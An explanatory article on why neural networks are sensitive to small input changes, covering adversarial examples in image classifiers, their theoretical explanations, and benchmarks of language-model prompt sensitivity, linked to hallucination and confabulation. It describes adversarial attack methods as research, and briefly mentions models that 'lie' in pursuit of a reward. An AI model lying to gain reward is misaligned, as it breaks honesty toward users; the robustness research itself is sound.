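# Sensitivity of neural networks to small input changes, and its link to hallucination and confabulation

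## What counts as a small change, a hallucination and a confabulation

Neural networks are programs, trained on large amounts of data, that recognise images, translate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have two well-known faults. First, a change in the input that a person would ignore or not notice can alter the output. Second, language models, the networks that produce text, sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which most people now call hallucination. Researchers disagree about how the two faults are related.

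Two language models can make the same mistake on a question, and so score alike on an ordinary benchmark, yet respond differently when the answer options are reordered. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives an example from Med-HALT, a set of medical questions for measuring hallucination. The question concerns a woman, 28 weeks pregnant, who is being tested for Lyme disease after developing fever, chills and joint pain. Two models from Meta's Llama 3 family made the same mistake on it. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi then shuffled the answer options, which doesn't change the right answer. Llama3-8B chose different drugs for different orders. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a version with further training to follow instructions, kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy that amoxicillin does not share.

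### From network to answer

Mathematically, a neural network is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). For an image classifier, x is a list of pixel values and f(x) is a list of scores, one for each label. Training sets the function's many adjustable numbers, called weights, which then usually stay fixed while people use the network.

A language model takes in text and computes scores for what might come next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Each token in its vocabulary gets a score, the logit z, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

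pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Sampling means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. T is the temperature, and lowering it concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2.0 and 1.9. Their probabilities are about 52% and 48% at T = 1, and about 73% and 27% at T = 0.1. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. The gap between the top two logits, 0.1 here, is the logit margin.

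An answer can vary because the same prompt was run with a different random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) or because the prompt changed. If a model gives two drugs a probability of 50% each, whatever order they are listed in, two runs will disagree half the time even though the model is insensitive to the order. If a model instead gives one drug 99% under one order and another drug 99% under a different order, repeated runs of either prompt will almost always agree even though the model is very sensitive to the order. Variation across seeds therefore doesn't necessarily show how sensitive a model is to its input, though both kinds of variation are often called inconsistency.

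### Kinds of small change

A perturbation is a small change to an input. It can be random noise, such as a small number added to each pixel of an image and drawn independently of the network, or it can be adversarial, meaning chosen to cause the largest error. For a network f, an input x with correct label y, and a maximum size ε, an adversarial search looks for the change δ that makes the error of f(x + δ) against y as large as possible while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A network may keep its answer under random noise of a given size but change it under an adversarial perturbation of the same size, because random noise usually points in a typical direction, while the search finds the worst one.

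The size of a change to text depends mostly on how much it changes the meaning for a reader. Shuffling the options in the Lyme question rearranges much of the prompt, but it is a meaning-preserving change, and the correct answer stays the same. A typo or a rewording is also a small change in this sense if it leaves the meaning alone, though this can be hard to guarantee. For a benchmark with no options to shuffle, Ganesh and colleagues used software to paraphrase the prompts, and they acknowledge that they did not explicitly check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

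Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which meaning-preserving changes to a prompt alter a model's answer. Counting prompt-sensitive questions requires a cut-off. Ganesh and colleagues call a question prompt-sensitive when two randomly chosen versions of its prompt lead to the same choice less than 80% of the time. This definition does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so a model can be prompt-sensitive on a question that it answers correctly under the usual wording.

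When a small edit introduces a false detail, the output should change a lot. The answer to "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" is 1911. If "second" is changed to "third", no date is correct, because she won only two, and the model should point this out. A model that gives a date anyway has reacted too little to the edit. Experiments that plant false details in prompts therefore measure something other than prompt sensitivity, and a model that ignored every small change would do badly on them.

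Changes to the training data differ from all of these because they alter the function, not the input. Training on a dataset D produces weights w(D), so the output is f(x; w(D)). A few bad documents in D can affect the answers to many prompts that contain no errors, whereas a typo in a prompt affects only one answer. Those documents could cause a false answer even in a network whose output barely changes under small changes to x.

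### How far an output can move

The usual measure of sensitivity to inputs is the Lipschitz constant, which carries the name of the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. In other words, it is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. The function f(x) = 3x has a Lipschitz constant of 3. Because the definition ranges over all pairs, it describes the worst case: a low L guarantees that outputs move slowly everywhere, while a high L shows only that somewhere there are two inputs between which the output moves fast. Those inputs may be ones that nobody would ever supply. For text there is a further difficulty, since the formula needs a distance between prompts. Researchers can borrow one from the lists of numbers by which a model represents its tokens,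 but such a distance follows meaning only roughly.

A low Lipschitz constant does not prevent an answer from flipping. A classifier outputs the label with the highest score, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie. When an input crosses this boundary, the label changes abruptly even though the scores change smoothly. Let m be the margin between the top two scores and K the Lipschitz constant of that margin. An input change of size ε can shift the margin by at most Kε, so the label cannot change if Kε is smaller than m. Close to the boundary, m is nearly zero, so a tiny input change can flip the label even when K is small.

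If the earlier logits of 2.0 and 1.9 belong to tetracycline and amoxicillin, tetracycline leads by 0.1. With K = 0.5, a change of size 0.3 can shift the margin by 0.15, which would put tetracycline 0.05 behind. At a temperature of 1, its probability would fall from about 52% to about 49%, a difference that would take thousands of sampled answers to notice. Under greedy decoding, however, the model's answer would switch to amoxicillin. A flipped answer can therefore come from a steep function or from a small initial margin, and counting flips alone cannot distinguish the two.

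### Two borrowed words

The term "hallucination" was first used in computer vision for something useful, adding plausible detail to a picture. An example is the "face hallucination" algorithm that Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published in 1999 for sharpening low-resolution images of faces. Machine translation researchers later used the word for a failure, and by 2017 it meant translations that had nothing to do with the source text. The word became common in everyday speech after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023.

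Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that hallucination is commonly defined as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source, but that the term now covers "a vast array of failures of faithfulness and factuality". Faithfulness is agreement with a document the user supplied, and factuality is agreement with the world. In this wide sense, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, whatever the cause and whether or not the model would produce it again.

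Many researchers dislike hallucination as a metaphor, since a human hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. Some prefer confabulation, a term from the study of memory. People with Korsakoff's syndrome (a severe memory disorder), Alzheimer's disease and some other conditions fill gaps in their recall with invented events that they believe happened. *Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer* (O'Hagan, Keane and Flynn, 2025) traces the term to this use and reports that psychologists distinguish mild distortions of a real memory from rarer confabulations that can be wholly unlikely or bizarre.

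Farquhar and colleagues use the word much more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names it as KRAS G12D. They exclude consistent errors learned from common misconceptions in the training data, cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. A false answer that a model repeats across samples and rewordings, like the tetracycline answer, is a stable error.

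The boundary is not clean, because it rests partly on a symptom and partly on a cause. If a model's training text contained two rival myths about an event in equal measure, its answers might alternate between them from run to run. Those answers would count as arbitrary even though the fault lies in the data. Later authors have included a cause in the definition. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes confabulation as a model answering without enough knowledge, which results in arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers. Ganesh and colleagues write of "randomness" instead, partly to avoid treating the model as a person and partly to avoid claims about what it "knows".

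Neural network research also has an older use of "confabulation", for a false memory produced by changing the network rather than its input. In the 1990s the physicist Stephen Thaler cut connections at random in trained networks while he held their inputs constant. *Virtual Input Phenomena*, an account from Imagination Engines, the company Thaler founded, describes a network with its input fixed at (0, 0, 0). The network mostly kept producing patterns from its training until 20% of its weights were gone. It then produced a less symmetric pattern that the training had not contained, which the company calls a defective memory or "confabulation".

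Thaler (1995) used "hallucination" for much the same effect in *Death of a Gedanken Creature*, a speculative essay in a journal of near-death studies. The imaginary creature's brain is a tiny network with two sensors. Food sets off both sensors, the output neuron receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the creature approaches. If the connection that carries the −2 is cut, the neuron receives 2, which is above its threshold of 0.5, so the network signals a predator even though the food is still there. The essay gives little support for extending this toy example to dying human brains, but the arithmetic is sound. The false output comes from a change to the weights, while the input stays the same.

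Attractor networks show most clearly how such a false memory can be stable. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which a system moves from any nearby starting point. *Redundancy maximization as a principle of associative memory learning in Hopfield networks* explains how a Hopfield network, whose neurons all feed back into one another, stores patterns as attractors. When the network starts from a corrupted copy of a stored pattern, it updates itself until it reaches the original. Networks of this kind can also have stable states that nobody stored. Li, Ramanathan and colleagues (2015), in *Memory Dynamics in Attractor Networks*, include these among the "spurious points" that their design aims to avoid. The process that repairs a damaged true memory restores a false one just as readily, so small changes to the starting state make no difference to the error.

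O'Hagan and colleagues found false memories of this type in a reservoir computer, a network with random internal connections in which training adjusts only the output layer. They trained it to reproduce the Lorenz attractor, a butterfly-shaped path from a simplified model of the weather. Sometimes the network settled instead on a pattern it had not been trained to produce, an "untrained attractor". They argue that because the network's state stays bounded, it has to end up somewhere else when it fails to reconstruct the intended pattern. Which pattern emerges depends on the starting state, and near the dividing line between two patterns a small change could presumably switch a true memory for a false one. Away from that line, small changes leave the false memory in place. O'Hagan and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may exist in other learning systems, but they did not test language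 models, and the likeness to a repeated wrong drug is so far only an analogy.

With two such senses in circulation, it is easy to prove too much. One might reason that confabulations are unstable, that confabulations are hallucinations, and that hallucinations are therefore unstable. The argument fails even if everyone keeps to the narrow sense, because instability is how Farquhar and colleagues pick out a confabulation in the first place. Take a model that gives 100 false answers. If 90 of them change from run to run, there are 90 confabulations and every one is unstable. If only 10 change, there are 10 confabulations and every one is unstable. The definition holds in both cases, and what one wants to know is whether the number is nearer to 90 or to 10. (The older sense would "prove" that hallucinations are stable by the same trick.)

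Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circular argument. Because semantic entropy predicts wrong answers well, they infer that confabulations make up a large part of models' errors. Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers to one question spread over different meanings. Their claim is empirical, so further measurements could overturn it. Even if it is right, it concerns variation between seeds with the prompt held fixed, and connecting that variation to input sensitivity takes a further step. Any investigation of the link between input sensitivity and hallucination therefore has to start from hallucination in the wide sense, which leaves open whether a false answer is stable.

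There are four views of how sensitivity relates to hallucination. The first is that hallucination is itself a form of instability, in which small changes cause a sensitive network to give false answers. The second is that both problems come from pushing a network to be more accurate than its data can support. The third is that unstable answers are a sign of missing knowledge, so instability is a symptom of the problem and not a cause. The fourth is that hallucination comes from the statistics of learning from limited data and from tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance, an explanation that doesn't require sensitivity. These views differ on how many false answers are unstable, whether small faults in training data cause false answers, and whether making a network less sensitive reduces its false answers.

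## Why small changes can move a neural network's output

Most of what researchers know about why networks are sensitive comes from image classifiers. They are easier to study than language models because a pixel can change by any small amount, whereas a word can only be swapped for another word.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that a network can label a picture correctly but mislabel a copy that looks the same, contrary to what had been assumed. They searched for the smallest change to each picture that would produce a wrong label, using networks trained on handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs and frames from YouTube videos. For every picture, they found a change that was hard to see. One ImageNet network labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change to a pixel in such pictures was about 0.0065 on a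 scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Szegedy and colleagues called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

Szegedy and colleagues also checked whether these failures were specific to one network. They split 60,000 digit images into two halves, trained networks on each half and gave each network the adversarial examples made for the others. Examples made for one network caused 5.9% errors in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes by about two thirds, the error rates rose to 43% and 2.7%. The two networks had no training images in common, so part of the weakness must come from something they shared, such as the task or the way networks learn.

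Szegedy and colleagues then calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of the eight main layers of the ImageNet network. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11. Because a change can grow at every layer, the bounds multiply, and their product is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues note that a large upper bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. They guessed that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers on a number line, in that a random test practically never hits one, but some lie arbitrarily close to every point.

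### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler cause in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For small input changes, networks behave much like weighted sums, whose output can change a lot when many inputs each change slightly.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. If every input changes by 0.01 and each change has the same sign as its weight, each one raises the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and together they raise it by 1.0. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03. The aligned change therefore moves the score about √1,000, or 32, times as far as the random one.

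Suppose this classifier answers "cat" whenever the score is above zero, and a photograph scores 0.5. An aligned change of just over 0.005 per input is enough to stop it from answering "cat". With random signs, the change would have to be about 0.16 per input to typically shift the score by 0.5.

In general, with n inputs, an average weight size of m and a change of ε to each input, the aligned shift is εmn. It grows in proportion to n, while the random shift grows only with √n. The Lipschitz constant of this score is the length of its list of weights, 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.16, and the length of the input change is 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.316. Their product, 1.0, is the most that a change of that length can move the score. The aligned change reaches this maximum, and a typical random change reaches about a thirtieth of it.

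Whether such a shift flips a label depends on the margin. If ordinary scores were around 50, a shift of 1.0 would not change the label, so only experiments can show how often labels flip.

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after an aligned change of 0.25 per pixel, which is visible but leaves the digits easy for people to read. For deep networks, they used the gradient instead of the weights. The gradient describes how the error responds to a small change in each pixel. This shortcut worked well, although it should often fail if networks were strongly curved, because the gradient at the original picture would soon stop being a good guide. One deep network's error rate on digits rose from about 1% to 89.4%, and its average confidence on those mistakes was 97.6%. On ImageNet photographs, a change equal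 to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record was enough to alter a label.

The confidence figure matches the earlier example, in which two drugs each had a probability of 99% under a different order of options. High confidence on one input is not evidence that the answer would stay the same after a small change.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the comparison with rational numbers. They changed one picture step by step in the adversarial direction and recorded the network's scores. The wrong label persisted over a long, continuous stretch, so the errors formed a broad region. The breadth of this region also helps to explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so the same direction causes errors in all of them. When a deep network and a plain linear classifier both mislabelled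 an adversarial digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When the deep network was compared in the same way with a kind of network that responds only near particular stored points, the two agreed 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that linearity accounts for every shared mistake.

### Adversarial and random noise

The square root in the worked example also appears when the weights are unequal. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that for any linear classifier with d inputs, random noise must be roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the label. They extended the result to curved classifiers whose decision boundary bends little near the input. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 numbers, so the factor is about 400. In their illustration, a network labelled a cauliflower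 as an artichoke after an invisible adversarial change, while the random noise that caused the same mistake was clearly visible.

They also studied cases between the two. Suppose an attacker may search only among combinations of m randomly chosen directions, out of d. The required change is then about √(d/m) times the smallest one that works when all directions are allowed. If m is 1% of d, that is a factor of only 10, so a change can be almost entirely random and still alter the output at a size that people may not notice. Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. The measured sizes averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones, even when m was 1% of d. The proof assumes that decision boundaries have little curvature. Fawzi and colleagues could not calculate the curvature of real boundaries, so they inspected two-dimensional slices,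 where the boundaries looked nearly flat except where the regions of three or more labels met. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to sparse noise, rounding errors and noise that is correlated between pixels.

Measured accuracy shows the same gap. One of Szegedy and colleagues' digit networks misclassified every image after an adversarial change of about 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the same images, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them. Even with noise of 1.0, which left the digits hardly readable, their classifier was right 51% of the time.

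Random noise can also cause errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an ImageNet classifier that was right on 75.9% of clean photographs. Its accuracy averaged 40.3% across five levels of visible Gaussian noise. A version with extra training on noisy images was 57% accurate at the strongest noise level. JPEG compression of the same noisy pictures reduced its accuracy to 10%, although the compressed and uncompressed versions are difficult to tell apart by eye. In one case, its answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

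Nobody chose those compression artefacts to fool the classifier, but they are not independent from pixel to pixel, so the averaging that protects a classifier against random noise may not apply to them. The same may be true of typos and rewordings in chatbot prompts. Users don't look for the worst possible wording, so the success of adversarial attacks overstates the risk from everyday changes. But everyday changes have structure, so they may not get the protective factor of √d, which holds only for changes in a random direction.

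Defences such as adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarially altered images, have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Researchers measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after a set of attacks has searched for damaging changes within a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, or about 3%. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% for a 2023 model and calls it the state of the art on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks that model fifth on the same leaderboard, so the best result in 2026 was higher than 70.69%. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a lower range, 27% to 64%, for the robust models in its CIFAR-10 comparison, perhaps because it covers a different selection of models.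 Its best figure on ImageNet, with half the limit per pixel, is also 64%.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels about 95% of unaltered images correctly. Robust models do worse on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, their accuracy was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design.

### Why the boundary is so close

The √d rule relates two distances but takes the smaller one as given, so it doesn't explain why a decision boundary should run so near to ordinary pictures. The linear explanation soon became the best-known answer, but it isn't literally true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find exactly where a network's output changes slope along a line between two inputs. If the network were a single weighted sum around each picture, the slope would stay constant between a picture and its adversarial copy.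 The slope changed along that line, and it changed significantly more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Small aligned changes can still add up, because a path made of many straight pieces can climb steadily. The result is also consistent with the nearly flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues saw, since the function can have many kinks while the boundary where two scores tie stays almost straight.

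Ford and colleagues argue that the closeness needs no special explanation, because it follows from the mistakes that classifiers make in noise. Take a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 to each. The noisy copy lies about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 away from the original. In any one direction, however, it has typically moved only about 0.1. If the boundary is flat and 1% of noisy copies land on the wrong side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, because a bell curve has 1% of its area beyond that point. The nearest error is then at a distance of 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23, more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies. In symbols, if μ is the error rate in noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve,

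distance to nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error they could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the two were close for most images. For one ImageNet photograph, a network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest image classified that way would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189.

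Ford and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes no assumptions about the network. For a given error rate in Gaussian noise, errors are as far away as possible when the boundary is flat, so any classifier with an error rate of μ must have an error within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of at least half of its noisy images. The theorem concerns noisy images, while the usual attacks start from clean ones, so for clean images the argument still depends on the measured fit. If σ is 0.6, keeping errors more than 5 units away from most noisy images would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. Existing classifiers have far higher error rates. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on new noisy images.

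On this account, improving a network against attacks should also improve it against noise, and vice versa. Ford and colleagues found both effects on CIFAR-10, though training on noise helped only moderately against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on random noise gave almost no protection against attacks, as their digit network still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits. The two experiments used different images and different sizes of change, which may explain the disagreement. Ford and colleagues also found a clearer exception in a digit network that resisted small attacks after adversarial training. It correctly classified only 78.2% of digits with Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which blocks small changes, and its boundary was not flat.

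### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains this sensitivity through features of the data. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1, meaning that the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A feature can be useful without being robust, and because ordinary training rewards only accuracy, it does not discourage a network from using such features.

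Suppose images come in two classes and a classifier can use two measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Used alone, it classifies 84% of images correctly. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and classifies 98% correctly. Training for accuracy will favour the second. But an attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 can turn a typical +0.1 into −0.1, which reduces accuracy with the second measurement to about 2%. Accuracy with the first falls only to 79%. The second measurement is good evidence of the class, but its two averages are so close together that a small change can move an image from one to the other.

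To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of altered images with wrong labels. For example, they added a tiny adversarial change to an image of a dog so that a standard network output "cat", then labelled the image "cat", though it still looked like a dog to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have done no better than chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10. It scored 63.3% when the new labels were random. Some visible traces of the new class might have leaked into the altered images, so in a second version all images of the same class got the same wrong label, and anything a person could see in them pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for a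 network trained on the original images.

They also did the reverse, using an already robust network to make altered images that kept mainly the features it relied on. A classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way had considerable resistance to attacks, while one trained on images made the same way from a standard network had almost none. The weakness therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. It also follows that adversarial examples made for one network can fool others, since networks trained on similar data will pick up similar features. Of five network designs, the ones that learned best from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

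The experiment shows that adversarial changes can carry real information, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the word "features" more broadly. If non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should learn good general representations of images from them alone, and the paper argues that it doesn't.

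This account matters for the link between sensitivity and false answers because some sensitivity may be a side effect of using all the available evidence. In that case, removing it would reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues do not think this must always happen. They give an artificial example in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though ordinary training fails to find it.

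### Features that share directions

The most recent explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. A layer of a network represents an input as a list of d numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with d dimensions. Many researchers think networks represent a concept, such as "is in French", as a direction in this space. Only d directions can all be at right angles to each other, but networks seem to represent far more concepts than that. They do this by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

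The cost is interference. Let aᵢ be the strength of concept i and vᵢ its direction. Reading off concept j gives

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

which is the true strength plus a contribution from every other active concept whose direction overlaps with that of j. On natural inputs only a few concepts are active at once, so the sum stays small. Suppose that 100 other concepts each overlap with concept j by 0.1. If three of them are fully active, the error is at most 0.3. If an attacker instead activates all 100 at a strength of just 0.1, each with the sign that helps, the error is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0, as much as if concept j itself were fully present. This is the arithmetic of the linear example again, with concepts in the place of pixels.

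Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to pick the class with the most total evidence. The networks represented the classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, for example 90 classes in 30 dimensions, and still reached more than 95% accuracy. The researchers used the overlaps between the classes' directions to predict which change would do the most damage, then ran a standard attack to search for one. The predicted and discovered changes had a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0. Attacks transferred only 5% of the time between networks with different arrangements of directions, and the rate rose to 98% as the arrangements became alike.

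For realistic image classifiers the evidence is thinner. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks on them show the predicted structure. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that this part of the work measures correlations between the attacks and the overlaps in the final layer, and doesn't apply the formula to concepts recovered from the intermediate layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and that it is not necessary. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it may be the primary cause. They reason that networks learn thresholds that suppress interference as long as the total stays within its usual limits. An attacker can push the total interference beyond those limits at one layer, and the false activations then pass to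 the next layer as real ones.

This conflicts with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which an adversarial change is a pattern that really does go with the wrong class in the data, so a new network can learn from it. If the change were only a side effect of how one network has packed its concepts, a new network should learn nothing from it, and the scores of 63.3% and 43.7% are evidence against that as a complete explanation. Superposition could still account for the scores, because Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data influence which directions overlap. Two networks trained on similar data would then pack their concepts in similar ways, and a change made for one could carry information that the other can use. Separating the two accounts would require varying the amount of packing while keeping the predictive patterns in the data the same. Superposition implies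 that the network with more room for its concepts should be harder to fool, whereas non-robust features would leave both networks about equally easy to fool.

Superposition is also the explanation that applies most directly to language models, because it doesn't depend on pixels. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from a representation with 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for different tokens cannot all be at right angles to each other, though their experiments used synthetic data and images.

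## How language models respond to small changes in prompts and in arithmetic

Researchers cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, so they test language models by changing prompts in ways that preserve their meaning and comparing the answers.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changes to meaningless formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and the separators between parts of a prompt, could have a large effect on a model's performance. Models have improved a great deal since then, and many people assumed that larger models with broader training would become insensitive to such details. Few researchers had tested this, because most studies of prompt changes used small models.

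### Typos, stray characters and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on eight models in *Brittlebench*. Two were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The other six were downloadable Llama and Qwen models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights. The main results come from six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions).

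They altered the questions in four ways. Word-level changes introduced typos, split or merged words, deleted small words such as "of", or added spaces. Padding put five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt. Augmentation added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrasing used another language model, GPT-4o, to reword the question.

Each word had a 50% chance of getting typos, and each character in an affected word had a 50% chance of changing. Typos this heavy could change a question's meaning, so Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 altered questions. It judged that only five had lost information needed to answer them. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and their judgements matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. The few failures involved words or symbols essential to a question's logic, as when the software split "greater than".

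For each model and each type of change, the table below gives the percentage points of accuracy lost, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

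Each figure is the drop in score under the most damaging change of its type, so a typical change does less harm. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2 points.

The results partly support the assumption about scale. Padding lowered the smallest Llama model's score by more than 20 points and the two commercial models' scores by less than 2, but word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. GPT-5's losses may be larger than in ordinary use, because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, and they describe its results as a lower bound on what it can do. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have newer successors, so the figures do not describe the best models of late 2026.

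Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and it sometimes helped the downloadable ones. Models may be robust to rewording. But a language model that paraphrases a question may also put it into the standard phrasing that other language models handle best. If so, machine-written paraphrases understate the effect of human rewording. The same doubt applies to the paraphrases Ganesh and colleagues used.

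The effects of small changes also add up. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B fell more or less steadily as the number of typos in a prompt rose. When Romanou and colleagues applied two types of change to the same MMLU question, the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B fell by as much as 45%, far more than with any single change. The order of the two changes also affected the result.

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written step-by-step reasoning on prompts with typos, deleted words and extra spaces. Reasoning made the model more accurate overall, but these changes still lowered its accuracy by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 points without reasoning. The changes also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5.

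Losses of this size matter when people use test scores to compare models. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six downloadable models in 63% of cases.

### Hard questions and unstable answers

A model may get a question wrong because the question is hard for it, or because one version of the prompt happened to lead it astray. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 if a model answers a question correctly under a particular version of the prompt, and 0 if it does not. Then

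Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item is the variance in average score between questions. It is large when a model always gets some questions right and others wrong. V_prompt is the variance in score between versions of the same question, averaged over all questions. It is large when the model gets some versions of a question right and others wrong. The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by the total.

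Suppose a model answers ten questions. It always gets eight right and one wrong, and it gets the last one right under half of the versions. Its average score is 0.85, so the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. V_prompt is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the unstable question and zero for the others, which averages to 0.025. The brittleness score is 0.025 / 0.1275, or about 20%.

Now suppose the model learns the answer to the question it always got wrong. The average score rises to 0.95, the total variance falls to 0.0475 and the brittleness score rises to 53%, although no answer has become less stable. A high brittleness score can therefore mean that a model has few stable errors left.

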